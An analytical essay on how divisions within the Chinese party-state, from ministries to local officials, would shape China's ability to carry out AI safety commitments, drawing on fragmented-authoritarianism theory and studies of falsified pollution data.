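# How divisions inside the Chinese state affect the prospects for AI safety agreements

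## What China would have to do to carry out an AI safety agreement

An AI safety agreement is a commitment between governments to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, such as AI-run cyberattacks, weapons that act without human orders and models that escape human control. Chinese companies and laboratories build some of the world's most capable models, so an agreement without China would leave much of the danger unaddressed. Few binding commitments exist. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The two presidents nevertheless ended their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

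If Beijing signed a stronger commitment on AI models, several groups inside China would have to act for it to hold. Leaders would have to approve it, agencies turn it into rules, local officials enforce those rules, and companies change what they do. Commentators often describe China as a single actor that either keeps its word or breaks it, which leaves out these steps.

### The party-state

The Chinese Communist Party directs the government at every level, and scholars call the two together the party-state. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, and the few other members of the Politburo Standing Committee are at the top. Below them, Party commissions made up of senior leaders each steer one policy field across several ministries. A commission often uses an existing agency as its office. The China analyst Matt Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the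 Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main author and enforcer of binding AI rules, is the office of a commission chaired by Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi.

The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the ministries. Those involved in AI include the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT); and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). Sheehan writes that ministries and the CAC have issued almost all of China's AI regulations, while the bodies above them give political direction and approval. The Party holds the real power, which it exercises through direct reporting lines or Party committees inside state organisations. The armed forces are outside the State Council and answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs.

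Below the central government, mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments, and below them are cities, counties and townships. Each level has its own smaller versions of many central agencies.

Each of these bodies has a bureaucratic rank, and bodies of equal rank cannot give each other binding orders. A ministry has the same rank as a province, so the minister of industry cannot command the governor of Guangdong or another minister. If they disagree, they bargain or take the dispute to a higher authority, such as a vice premier or a Party commission.

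A local office also answers to two authorities. A city's industry bureau reports up a vertical line (*tiao*) to MIIT and across a horizontal line (*kuai*) to the city government, which usually pays its staff and decides their careers. The Diplomat's *China's 'Fragmented Authoritarianism' During the COVID-19 Pandemic* uses these two lines to explain why orders from Beijing produce different results in different places. Fragmented authoritarianism is the theory that authority below the top leaders is divided in this way. Local leaders pledge to meet targets that their superiors set, and answer personally for missing them. An order without a target therefore competes for their attention with orders on which their careers depend.

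### From a signature to a laboratory

To carry out a commitment on AI, China would need six things in sequence: the leaders' consent, a law or regulation, a technical standard, local enforcement, compliance by companies and laboratories, and reports back to Beijing. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes much the same sequence for pollution treaties. Governments may promise each other to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 percent, but power stations and drivers produce the gas, so each government has to pass a law or issue a decree, write detailed regulations and build a system to enforce them.

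China could promise, for example, that no Chinese developer will release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) before testing how well it can carry out cyberattacks. Current diplomacy comes fairly close to this. Ahead of the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a new dialogue there would include sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

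Xi and his closest colleagues would have to approve an agreement, and they would probably not do so until the agencies concerned had finished debating it. This is normal in any large government. Chayes and Chayes recount that the US State Department drafted a position for the 1985 ozone convention, which nine other bodies then had to clear. China sent representatives of six bodies to its 2024 AI talks with the United States. Any of the six might object to a promise on testing, but only a body with a veto could block it, and outsiders can seldom tell which bodies have one. An important treaty would also need ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

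The regulation would most likely come from the CAC, which already runs a system of mandatory registration and pre-deployment testing for AI models. It built that system to control political content, Sheehan notes, but in roughly the past two years the CAC and the organisations under it have begun to address other risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks. The CAC would act with MIIT, which co-signs its AI regulations, and the NDRC, which has signed the main ones since mid-2023. Together they would have to settle what the promise left vague, such as whether a company "releases" a model when it uses the model only inside the firm or gives it to a few customers. A narrow definition could exempt the models that worry a foreign partner most.

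China would next need a technical standard for any test the regulation requires. The standard would have to specify which attacks the model should attempt, what tools it gets, what score counts as dangerous and who runs the test. If the pass mark were too easy, every developer could obey the regulation and the promise would achieve nothing. The natural place for this work would be the new working group on AI safety and security in TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, also takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. It may not want to share what it knows about attack methods with civilian standard-setters, and even less with Americans.

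Many Chinese policies have run into trouble with local enforcement. In May 2022, the National Health Commission planned COVID-19 testing booths within a 15-minute walk in all major cities, but a different agency announced that local governments would bear the whole cost. The Diplomat reported that Langzhong, a small city in Sichuan, told residents to pay 3.5 renminbi a week themselves, and that the tests there soon became "voluntary". The health commission later conceded that the need for regular testing depended on local conditions. The comparison with AI is limited, because mass testing needed staff and money in hundreds of cities, while only a small number of Chinese developers can build frontier models. Beijing could inspect those developers directly if it had enough people able to judge tests of their models.

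Developers would have to run the tests honestly and hold back any model that failed. A company could lose customers by delaying a release, and its local government may be counting on the company's growth. A developer could also technically comply with the rule by submitting one version for testing and releasing another.

Finally, leaders in Beijing have to learn of failures. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model must tell a regulator, and a local regulator must tell Beijing, though both may expect to be blamed. Reporting is a weak point in many treaties. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report yearly consumption, according to Chayes and Chayes. Most of the countries that fell short were developing ones that lacked the expertise to collect the data. AI reporting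 in China is more likely to fail because officials are reluctant to report bad news than because they lack expertise. Either way, leaders in Beijing could believe China was complying with the agreement when its companies were violating it.

### How much different commitments ask for

Testing before release would need all six links, but other commitments need fewer. The table lists five kinds of commitment, ordered roughly from those that involve the fewest Chinese bodies to those that involve the most.

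| Commitment | Who in China would have to act | Links it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging views | Top leaders and the ministries that send delegates | Consent |
| Keeping humans in charge of weapons | Top leaders, the Central Military Commission, the armed forces and their suppliers | Consent, then military orders and standards in place of civilian ones |
| Warning of incidents | Top leaders, the office that runs the channel, regulators, and any developer that has an incident | Consent, company conduct, reporting |
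| Testing before release | Top leaders, the CAC, MIIT, the NDRC, standards bodies, local offices and all frontier developers | All six |
| Limiting training | All of those involved in testing, plus chip suppliers, data-centre operators and the local governments that host them | All six, and probably access for foreign inspectors |

Beijing can warn another government about an AI incident only if the laboratory involved has reported it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements on the new incident channel left out who would staff it and what would follow an alert.

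The pledge on weapons is unusual because it involves hardly any private conduct. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chayes and Chayes discuss a similar case, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Only states test nuclear weapons, and any state can refrain from testing, so a government could keep that treaty by controlling its own actions. A pledge on AI weapons is somewhat harder to keep, because commanders and engineers would need a shared definition of human involvement. Still, China's leaders could not easily blame a breach on a province or a private company.

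A limit on the computing power used for training is at the other extreme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes what it would take to verify compliance with such a limit. Inspectors or devices on the chips would first have to establish where the AI chips were. Data-centre operators would then have to account for how the chips were being used. Developers can spread one training run over many sites, so even a site with around 5,000 chips might need monitoring. In China, that could involve local governments that have sought investment in data centres.

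Counting the agencies involved gives only a rough ranking of difficulty, because one powerful agency that stands to lose from an agreement can do more damage to it than ten slow ones.

### Why states break agreements

A government may break a commitment because its leaders decided to, or because they could not make others keep it. This distinction is part of an old dispute among scholars of treaties.

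Chayes and Chayes hold that states rarely violate treaties deliberately, and they give three more common causes of noncompliance. The first is ambiguous treaty language, which lets parties disagree in good faith about what is forbidden. The second is that governments may lack the money, expertise or administrative reach to control the people whose behaviour the treaty is meant to change. Rich states can fail at this too. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both countries had export controls. The third is that social and economic change takes time, so a country that falls short this year may still be moving towards compliance. Their account of bureaucracies also fits China well. Officials who dislike a treaty rarely call for breaking it, but argue over what its words require, usually after the work of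 carrying it out has begun.

If this view is right, clearer rules, technical help and more openness will improve compliance more than threats will. But Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how often states comply in general. They take it as a working assumption that states tend to keep agreements, and defend it as more useful than the opposite assumption.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may only mean that states sign easy treaties. They compare this to a school orchestra that still makes few mistakes after losing most of its rehearsals, perhaps because it has switched to easier music. They focus instead on an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Their core argument is that the deeper the agreement, the more a state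 gains by cheating, and the heavier the punishment needed to prevent it. In their model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent. To sustain a 5 percent cut, each must expect cheating to bring two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

Downs and colleagues also cite cases in which states plainly chose to cheat. Japan secretly broke the naval limits of the 1920s, and the United States and Italy also built ships over the limits. Under the postwar trade rules, the most conspicuous cause of violations was pressure from domestic industries that wanted protection. Downs and colleagues do not claim that these counterexamples are typical, so the cases cannot show how common deliberate cheating is.

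It is useful to judge AI commitments by their depth, meaning how much they require a state to change what it would otherwise do. China already makes developers test models before deployment, for its own reasons, so a promise to test for cyberattack ability might require only a modest change. China might well keep that promise, but its partners would learn little about whether it would keep a harder one. A cap on training would be deep, because every developer and every city with a data centre could gain by exceeding it.

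When a divided state fails to carry out a policy, it is also hard to tell whether its leaders chose not to or were unable to. The local governments that dropped mass COVID-19 testing couldn't afford it, but that was because Beijing had chosen not to pay. Downs and colleagues describe a similar choice in trade, where leaders deliberately keep penalties for violations low so that they can give in when an industry presses them hard enough. China's leaders could likewise sign an AI agreement in good faith and then decline to use the money or political authority needed to make companies and provinces obey. Foreign pressure might change that decision, but it would do much less if the leaders were already trying to enforce the agreement and regulators had too few people who could run the safety tests.

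## Theories of how divided the Chinese state is

Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about how far Chinese officials can change, delay or ignore what their leaders decide. Their theories have different implications for whether Beijing could agree quickly to an AI safety commitment, whether it could make others carry it out, and whether it would learn of failures.

### The bargaining model

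Fragmented authoritarianism began as an account of energy policy. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Lieberthal and Oksenberg studied the bodies involved in oil, coal and electricity, including the forerunners of today's NDRC and MOST, three energy ministries, the Ministry of Finance, the Bank of China and the state offshore oil company.

A large energy project needed the agreement of several such bodies. To build a dam, for example, the electric-power ministry needed money from the finance ministry, a place in the national plan and a province willing to relocate villagers. The province had the same rank as the ministry, so it could refuse to move anyone until it got a larger share of the electricity. Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, use "bargaining" to mean negotiations like this one, over resources, between bodies that can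 in effect veto each other.

Bargaining also continued after the leaders had approved a project. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (Lim 2021) explains that lower bodies controlled things the project needed, and that officials thought it normal to revise a policy as it passed down the hierarchy. A project could stall because one body held out, or go ahead in a form its sponsors had not planned.

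The economic reforms of the late 1970s and 1980s deepened these divisions. Localities and agencies gained funds outside the central budget that they could spend on their own priorities. Leaders punished officials less for backing ideas that were later rejected, so officials argued harder for what their agencies wanted. Beijing also began to insist on serious feasibility studies, which agencies used to gather evidence for their favourite projects.

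In proposing the model, Lieberthal and his co-authors accepted parts of two older views, but thought both neglected the bureaucracy between the top leaders and the localities, which affects what leaders know and what happens to their decisions. One view explained Chinese policy almost entirely by the top leaders' preferences and power struggles. The other described a "cellular" country whose localities could blunt orders from above and block information from below.

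### The 1992 refinement

Lieberthal and Lampton acknowledged a large gap in the early research. Foreign scholars had interviewed widely in the economic agencies but much less in the Party, the police, the personnel system or the armed forces. None had regular access to anyone ranked minister or higher. Lieberthal and Lampton therefore brought together scholars who had studied other parts of the state, to find out how far the model applied.

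Bargaining was less common outside economic policy. Education officials had few resources to trade, and worked towards vague central standards by trial and adjustment. Melanie Manion studied a policy of retiring elderly officials and found that the main issue was whether intermediate officials complied at all. They treated a flexible or ambiguous policy as no policy, but were more likely to carry out one that was clear, detailed and consistent with their other duties.

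Lieberthal and Lampton concluded that officials tend to bargain when tangible resources are at stake, each side needs the other, and the rules are unclear. They found the most severe fragmentation between the ministries and the provinces, with power highly concentrated above and below those levels. By these criteria, a limit on AI training would provoke more bargaining than a testing rule, because the limit would determine who could use scarce chips. Manion's finding also suggests that officials might ignore a testing rule that left "release" undefined.

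The 1992 volume, published two decades before Xi came to power, also considered what would happen if the leaders tried to take power back. No law or norm prevented this, but unless a new strongman emerged or the leaders firmly agreed among themselves, officials at every lower level would probably sabotage their orders. And if a more centralized system produced less information, those officials could quietly regain some freedom by manipulating what they told their superiors.

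### Outsiders who enter through the cracks

By the 2000s, people whom the original model had left out were taking part in the bargaining. Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, calls them policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time, money or reputation in promoting a policy. Some were officials only loosely connected with the policy, and others were journalists or NGO campaigners. Divisions between agencies gave them opportunities to influence policy. For example, an official in a seismological bureau could safely warn that a dam would stand on unstable ground, because such warnings were the bureau's job.

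Mertha compared three disputes over dams in south-west China in the early 2000s. In the first, the state power company Huadian wanted to build a chain of 13 hydropower stations on and around the Nu River. The NDRC held a meeting on the plan in August 2003 and approved it in two days. Huadian then hurried to get State Council approval before 1 December, when a new law on environmental impact assessment would take effect. Mou Guangfeng, an official at the environmental protection agency, asked an activist, Wang Yongchen, for help. She and other campaigners mobilised scientists and the press, and Huadian missed the deadline. In February 2004 Premier Wen Jiabao called for caution, which suspended the project, but its future was still uncertain when Mertha wrote.

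The Sichuan government cancelled the Yangliuhu dam in August 2003 after opposition from local officials and journalists. The dam would have stood at Dujiangyan, a 2,000-year-old irrigation system. Its supporters presented it as a way to develop China's poorer west, but its opponents presented it as a threat to the country's cultural heritage. This allowed the Cultural Relics Bureau, which otherwise had no say over dams, to join the dispute, and almost 200 media outlets covered the story.

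The opponents lost at Pubugou. Residents objected to the compensation for losing their homes, and between 50,000 and 100,000 people eventually occupied the site. The government responded with a news blackout and a police crackdown, and construction began a year late.

Mertha attributes the different results to how well each side "framed" the issue, meaning how it described the issue to win allies. Heritage was a frame almost nobody wanted to oppose, while the Pubugou residents never found an alternative to the government's talk of development and social stability. But the mass occupation may explain the crackdown just as well. Three cases from one region and one industry can't separate the two explanations, and Mertha warns against generalising from them.

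He therefore chose foreign trade, a field in which outsiders should have had very little influence. In 1994 the United States began to require child-resistant mechanisms on lighters worth two dollars or less, and lighter exports from Wenzhou fell by 70 percent in a month. When the European Union planned a similar rule with a two-euro threshold, Huang Fajing, a Wenzhou manufacturer, asked Chinese officials for help. They told him that lighters were not strategically important. Huang then paid for a conference of factory owners and reporters, and gave it a title that recalled past boycotts of Japanese goods. The press covered the rule as a case of a foreign power treating China unfairly.

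Huang was also lucky in his timing, because the Ministry of Commerce had just set up a bureau to fight foreign trade barriers and it needed a first case. The bureau sent several delegations to Europe, with Huang among the members. The EU eventually banned lighters that were not child-resistant, but it used technical criteria that made the price threshold largely irrelevant. The Chinese side considered this a significant victory.

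This case resembles an AI agreement more than the dam cases do. A businessman with no official post got China to contest a foreign safety rule that its officials had at first been content to ignore. An AI company that disliked an international testing requirement could try the same thing by describing the tests as an American attempt to slow China down, and it might find an agency that welcomed the argument. But all of Mertha's cases predate Xi's rule, and the press and campaign groups they depended on now have less freedom.

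### Integrated fragmentation

Other scholars asked what keeps such a divided system together. Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard of the Copenhagen Business School recounts that many expected the Party to collapse after it crushed the 1989 protests, but that it recovered and renewed itself. He proposed the term "integrated fragmentation" for a system that strong forces pull apart and the Party pulls back together.

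His main example is the large state-owned company. In The Diplomat's *Can China Keep Controlling Its SOEs?* (2018), Brødsgaard writes that the heads of these companies had the rank of vice minister and often outranked the officials who were supposed to regulate them. Some companies ignored national policy abroad, and the Ministry of Commerce had to issue rules restricting the China National Petroleum Corporation in Sudan because its activities were harming China's image. But the Party's personnel department appoints the heads of the 53 largest state companies and can move them into government, so managers who hope for a government career have good reason to respect the Party's wishes. Zhang Guoqing, for example, went from running an arms manufacturer to being vice mayor and later mayor of Chongqing.

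The Party has less control over appointments in AI. Several of China's leading developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are private companies, and the Party does not choose their chief executives in the same way. It would have to influence them through regulation, Party members on the staff and the threat of punishment.

*Integrated fragmentation and the role of leading small groups in Chinese politics* (Tsai 2026) applies Brødsgaard's idea to the leading small groups, several of which became Party commissions in 2018. A group's leader can often block the promotion of the agency heads who sit on it, which limits how hard they bargain. In one case Tsai describes, a retired leader complained that an official had skipped the group's meetings and disobeyed orders, and the complaint delayed the official's promotion by a year.

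Much still depends on the person in charge. In 2007 Vice-Premier Wu Yi took over a group on product quality and food safety, and for eight months she forced ministries and provinces to cooperate. Tsai writes that after Wu retired, the group practically stopped working, enforcement slackened, and a scandal over contaminated milk powder followed. An AI commitment that depended on one powerful sponsor could fail even if Beijing never decided to abandon it.

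### Xi's top-level design

Xi set out to reduce the fragmentation through "top-level design", an idea he adopted soon after becoming Party leader in November 2012. Liu He, an economist who later became vice premier, described it as a structure for coordinating economic, social and political reforms, with set goals, priorities and order. The term had appeared in the Party's October 2010 proposals for the five-year plan, according to *Top-level Design for Supremacy*, a study of economic policymaking under Xi.

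Local officials used to try out policies, and Beijing spread the ones that worked. According to ChinaFile's *What Does Xi Jinping's Top-Down Leadership Mean for Innovation in China?*, Xi's rigid approach ended this practice. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Local Policymakers' Strategic Adaptation to Political Centralization* (2024) similarly describes Xi as turning existing institutions into "connective tissue" between the central and local governments to eliminate fragmentation and local discretion. Many local officials supported the changes because they too saw corruption and wasteful competition in the old system.

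Decisions at the top have become more concentrated. Xi created commissions on reform, cyberspace and national security, each covering several policy fields, and he leads all three. Tsai argues that the reform commission now does more than the Politburo to determine policy. At its first meeting, in March 2018, it reviewed 15 documents, while the Politburo reviewed one at its meeting the next month. Document counts are a crude measure, since one document can matter more than 15 others. Still, Xi has to deal with only two or three other members of the Politburo Standing Committee in such a commission, compared with six in the full committee.

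Concentrated decisions may not produce uniform results. Lim examined military-civil fusion, Xi's programme for combining military and civilian industry and research. Xi made it a national strategy and in 2017 became chair of a new commission to run it, which should have favoured direction from the top. His predecessor had not managed to create even a body linking the government and the military on the subject. But about a dozen defence conglomerates still controlled research, production and procurement in their own industries. The military, the NDRC (China's economic planning agency) and the agency that oversees state companies did not seem to want the same reforms. Provinces were also setting up their own versions of the programme without a common guideline from Beijing.

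Lim concluded that it was too early to discard the bargaining model, though it needed to take more account of hierarchy and individual leaders. He also points out that Beijing may have deliberately left the provinces some freedom in order to encourage initiative, so variation between provinces does not by itself show that the leaders have lost control. Xi has complained of obstacles at the start, middle and end of the policy process, which he calls the "first kilometre", "middle obstruction" and "last kilometre". According to *Top-level Design for Supremacy*, top-level design made some bureaucratic problems worse and added new ones.

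Scholars also disagree about whether Xi's system could survive him. Tsai's *Institutional centralisation* contrasts two political scientists' views. Joseph Fewsmith holds that limits on a leader's time in office were only a norm, which Xi could overturn because no real institution protected it. Andrew Nathan replies that Xi almost always works through formal bodies and has written many new rules for them. Fewsmith is mainly concerned with succession and Nathan with how the leadership runs the state, so both could be right. In that case, Xi's commissions might enforce an AI agreement effectively while he leads the Party, but a successor might dismantle them.

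### Foreign policy and AI

Monique Taylor and Jeremy Garlick, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation*, argue that the bargaining model no longer fits Chinese foreign policy. They call the current system "flexible authoritarianism", in which the leaders set broad goals, and ministries, companies and the armed forces choose how to pursue them within unwritten limits, the "bounds of the permissible". Those who go too far face punishment or replacement. Their example is CEFC, a private Chinese company that was supposed to promote China's interests in the Czech Republic. A state-owned company replaced it after senior figures were accused of corruption and CEFC failed to finance the investments it had agreed to make.

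The CEFC case shows that Beijing can correct an agent that embarrasses it, but the correction came after the damage. Late correction may be good enough for investments, but it would be a poor safeguard against the release of a dangerous AI model, because nobody could recall the model once people had copied it. Taylor and Garlick also suggest that China's apparent inconsistencies are often deliberate attempts to confuse rivals. If both consistent and inconsistent behaviour count as evidence of central direction, their theory is hard to disprove.

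Other researchers see fragmentation in foreign policy too. According to a review by Summers, Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri's book *Fractured China* (2021) draws on the bargaining model and adds that domestic agencies have acquired roles abroad. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *A World Safe for Autocracy* describes how contests among local governments, industries and Party factions make Beijing's behaviour differ from its stated commitments, on matters from environmental rules to trade. It also argues that Beijing finds it harder to make concessions on issues central to the Party's legitimacy, such as Taiwan, than on peripheral ones. AI safety might have been peripheral ten years ago, but Beijing now treats AI as vital to growth and security.

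Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, applies the debate to AI. China's national AI plan of 2017 told local governments to develop AI industries and build industrial parks, and many put economic gain ahead of Beijing's security goals. China aimed to produce 70 percent of the semiconductors it needed by 2025, but was estimated to produce only about 30 percent in 2024. Beijing took more control after US export controls cut off foreign supplies, a shift Bartley dates to 2022. Bartley describes the result as a hybrid in which local governments and companies still have considerable freedom where growth is the main aim, while the Party asserts direct control over technologies it considers strategic, including chips and advanced computing.

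Bartley's evidence shows a change in what Beijing wants more clearly than a change in what local governments do. In July 2025, three years after the shift, Xi was still publicly criticising local governments for reckless investment in strategic industries. The evidence is also about building AI, and a local government may willingly obey an order to build a computing centre but resist an order to leave it idle. Control on security grounds could even make an international agreement harder, because officials who regard AI as a strategic asset may not want foreigners to know how the models perform.

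### What the theories predict for an AI agreement

Only Bartley wrote about AI, and he did not discuss a safety agreement. The table shows what each theory would imply for one.

| Theory | Speed of consent | Execution | Information reaching the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining model | Slow if agencies or provinces stand to lose resources | Changes at each level, least where orders are clear and leaders united | Filtered by agencies with interests to protect |
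| Policy entrepreneurs | Unpredictable, because outsiders can reopen settled questions | Depends on which companies or experts find allies in government | Better where journalists and experts can speak |
| Integrated fragmentation | Fast once a senior leader takes charge | Good while that leader pays attention | Good on whatever the leader's commission follows, poor on the rest |
| Top-level design, as intended | Fast | Uniform across the country | Good if inspections work |
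| Flexible authoritarianism | Fast if the agreement serves national strategy | True to the leaders' aims, loose in detail | Enough to catch serious breaches, perhaps late |
| Security control over AI | Depends on leaders concerned with security | Tight for chips and frontier models, looser for ordinary uses | Good inside China, with little passed to foreigners |

A quick signature would be weak evidence about which theory is right, since the agencies might have finished bargaining in private beforehand. The September 2026 decision to set up an incident channel is also a weak test, because it took almost nothing away from any agency or province. A commitment that took more away from them would be a better test. If Beijing accepted a cap on training and enforced it within months, without exemptions for favoured provinces or companies, that would count strongly against the bargaining model.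 If enforcement instead differed widely between provinces that had received the same detailed orders, top-level design would have failed by its own standard.

Some of the other theories would take longer to test. Tsai's version of integrated fragmentation would look weaker if an AI rule still worked well after its powerful sponsor had retired. Flexible authoritarianism would look weaker if leaders knew about a serious breach that harmed China's interests and still failed to punish it. Mertha's theory would lose much of its relevance if companies and experts repeatedly tried to change AI rules and never succeeded. Bartley's would look weaker if local governments kept building large training centres against Beijing's explicit orders. Foreign observers could probably see differences between provinces or new exemptions in published rules, but they would seldom know what leaders had known about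 a breach.

### Whether centralization removes fragmentation

Elizabeth Perry reviews four books in *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping* (2024) and suggests that Xi wants to replace fragmented authoritarianism with a "fused" kind, in which a disciplined Party is completely loyal to its leader. The books disagree about how far he has succeeded. Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung find that he has centralized power more than any leader since Mao, but that the party-state has become an echo chamber in which officials make a show of complying. Alfred Chan writes that Xi has concentrated decisions in the Party and in himself, but that lower levels still evade central policies.

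The most detailed evidence comes from Dali Yang's book on the first COVID-19 outbreak, in Wuhan. Yang had set aside the bargaining model 20 years earlier because he thought reforms had improved the system, but Wuhan led him back to it. The city had recently won a national award for public health, and its mayor hoped for promotion. According to Perry's account of the book, the award and his ambition gave him a reason to silence doctors who tried to warn the public. China had built an expensive system for reporting infectious diseases after SARS, but local officials did not activate it. The director of the national disease control centre learned of the outbreak from social media.

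Once Xi took charge, the same state confined more than 10 million people in Wuhan for 76 days. Central power was therefore strong when the leader gave a direct order, but of little use before he knew one was needed. Yang blames the delay on fragmentation rather than on Xi's centralization. But the awards and career incentives that encouraged silence came from above, so fragmentation and centralization seem to have caused the delay together. Perry does not choose between the books, and attributes part of their disagreement to their different subjects, since one is a biography and the others are about ideology, surveillance and the epidemic.

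On balance, the evidence suggests that Xi has mostly shifted fragmentation from decision-making to implementation, rather than removing it. Ministries are less able to delay decisions he wants, so China could consent to an AI agreement faster than the 1988 model implies. But he still depends on the bureaucracy to carry out his policies, which The Diplomat argues is why fragmentation persists. Officials who are afraid to object openly can still pretend to comply or withhold bad news, much as Lieberthal and Lampton expected. Wuhan is only one case, and a new virus is harder to recognise than a failed safety test. But Chinese leaders could recreate the mayor's incentives if they judged cities by how few AI incidents their laboratories reported.

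## What field studies and experiments show about local implementation

Beijing gives local officials more orders than they can carry out, so they choose among them. O'Brien and Li (1999), in *Selective policy implementation in rural China*, found that local officials pressed villagers to pay taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, all of which were unpopular. But the same officials ignored central rules against taking too much from villagers or coercing them.

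The difference was largely in what their superiors could measure. A county could check how much tax a township had collected, but hardly how roughly the township's staff had treated people while collecting it. O'Brien and Li trace the pattern partly to how the Party manages its officials, whom it calls cadres. Each level of government appoints and reviews the officials one level below it, so a township head has to please the county, not Beijing. Cadres pledge to meet a set of targets, and the measurable ones carry the most weight. O'Brien and Li also point to the end of the mass campaigns of Mao's time, which had exposed local officials to attack from below. Some villagers fought back by quoting Beijing's rules at the officials who broke them, which O'Brien and Li call "rightful resistance".

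Local officials can neglect an order without Beijing having lost control. In *State Capacity and Local Agent Control*, Edin (2003) drew on some 150 interviews, mainly in developed parts of Jiangsu, Shandong and Zhejiang. She argued that higher levels of government want officials to finish priority tasks and give them little reason to complete the rest. O'Brien later considered a stronger claim, drawn from the sociologist Zhou Xueguang's work, that scholars take Beijing's announcements too literally because the system can function only if officials ignore many of them. In an interview with Current Digest of the Chinese Press (2026), the political scientist Vivian Zhan made a related argument that selective enforcement is a deliberate tool of government.

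If these studies are right, a foreign government could learn more about China's intentions from the targets Beijing sets for city leaders than from the text of an AI regulation.

### Rewards and false readings

Researchers have measured implementation best in pollution control, where they can check official figures against other evidence. In the 2000s China published a daily air pollution index for major cities and counted any day with an index of 100 or less as a "blue-sky day". The central government graded 113 cities each year on their environmental record, with air quality the largest item, worth up to 20 points.

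*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang 2013) gives the rule used from 2006 to 2010 to score cities on their blue-sky days, meaning days with an air pollution index of 100 or less. A city got all 20 points if more than 85 percent of days in the year qualified, and none if fewer than 30 percent did. Between those limits, the score was 20 × (*p* − 0.30) / 0.55, where *p* is the share of blue-sky days. A city with 270 blue-sky days, or 74 percent of the year, got 16 points. Each further day added about a tenth of a point, whether the index had fallen from 150 to 50 or only from 101 to 100. Officials could therefore gain as much by understating a reading by one point as by cleaning the air.

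Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily readings for all 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They reasoned that neither polluters nor regulators can control the exact level of pollution on a given day, so true readings should be spread smoothly across the cut-off. If officials were lowering readings that narrowly missed it, there would be too few days just above the cut-off and too many just below. About half the cities showed this pattern in their figures for PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across. The figures for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day qualified, did not show it.

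The suspicious figures were most common on days with good visibility and little wind. Clear skies made a low reading believable, but the wind was too weak to have blown the pollution away. Cities also closed factories and restricted driving to reach their targets, but those measures actually lower pollution and should not produce a sharp break in the readings at one number. Ghanem and Zhang had no independent readings to check the figures against, so they call their evidence suggestive.

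The timing supports their interpretation. Chen, Jin and colleagues, in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, found a similar break in the published index for 37 large cities between 2000 and 2009. The break was larger after 2003, when Beijing began requiring that at least 80 percent of a city's days be blue-sky days for it to win a national environmental award.

### Automatic monitors

Local environmental bureaus used to collect pollution readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number. Beijing later introduced a system in which stations sent their data directly to the central government in real time. Cities joined in waves, with deadlines from January 2013. The system raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent.

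Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the post-automation average. Satellite measurements of haze did not jump, so the air had not become dirtier, and the instruments that measured PM10 had not changed.

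Cities could switch before their deadline, and some might have picked a clean season to hide earlier under-reporting. Greenstone and colleagues therefore also looked at the 84 cities that switched on the deadline, and found an even larger jump of 57 micrograms. Reported levels stayed higher over the following year.

The researchers could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities, and it was statistically significant in 33. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air had under-reported more, but the share of a city's officials convicted of corruption did little to predict under-reporting. This suggests that pressure to meet the targets mattered more than the general honesty of the local government.

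Automation may not have ended the problem. Turiel and Kaufmann's *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* compared government readings with those from US embassy monitors in five large cities between January 2015 and June 2017, after the switch to automated monitoring, and reported signs of misreporting. We can't tell from this sample how common misreporting was elsewhere.

### Pollution that the monitors miss

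Even when no one falsifies the readings, officials have a reason to clean up only the pollution that monitors cover. A station on a river detects waste from factories upstream but not downstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, compares upstream and downstream firms between 2000 and 2007, using data on 17,726 industrial firms around 161 stations.

Polluting firms just upstream of a monitoring station were at least 24 percent less productive than those just downstream, because they had spent money on treatment equipment and cleaner processes that added nothing to their output. In a separate set of heavy polluters, those just upstream discharged about 57 percent less organic pollution. Firms in clean industries showed no productivity gap, and only polluters within a few kilometres of a station were affected. Local governments also charged upstream firms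 higher discharge fees, although they polluted less.

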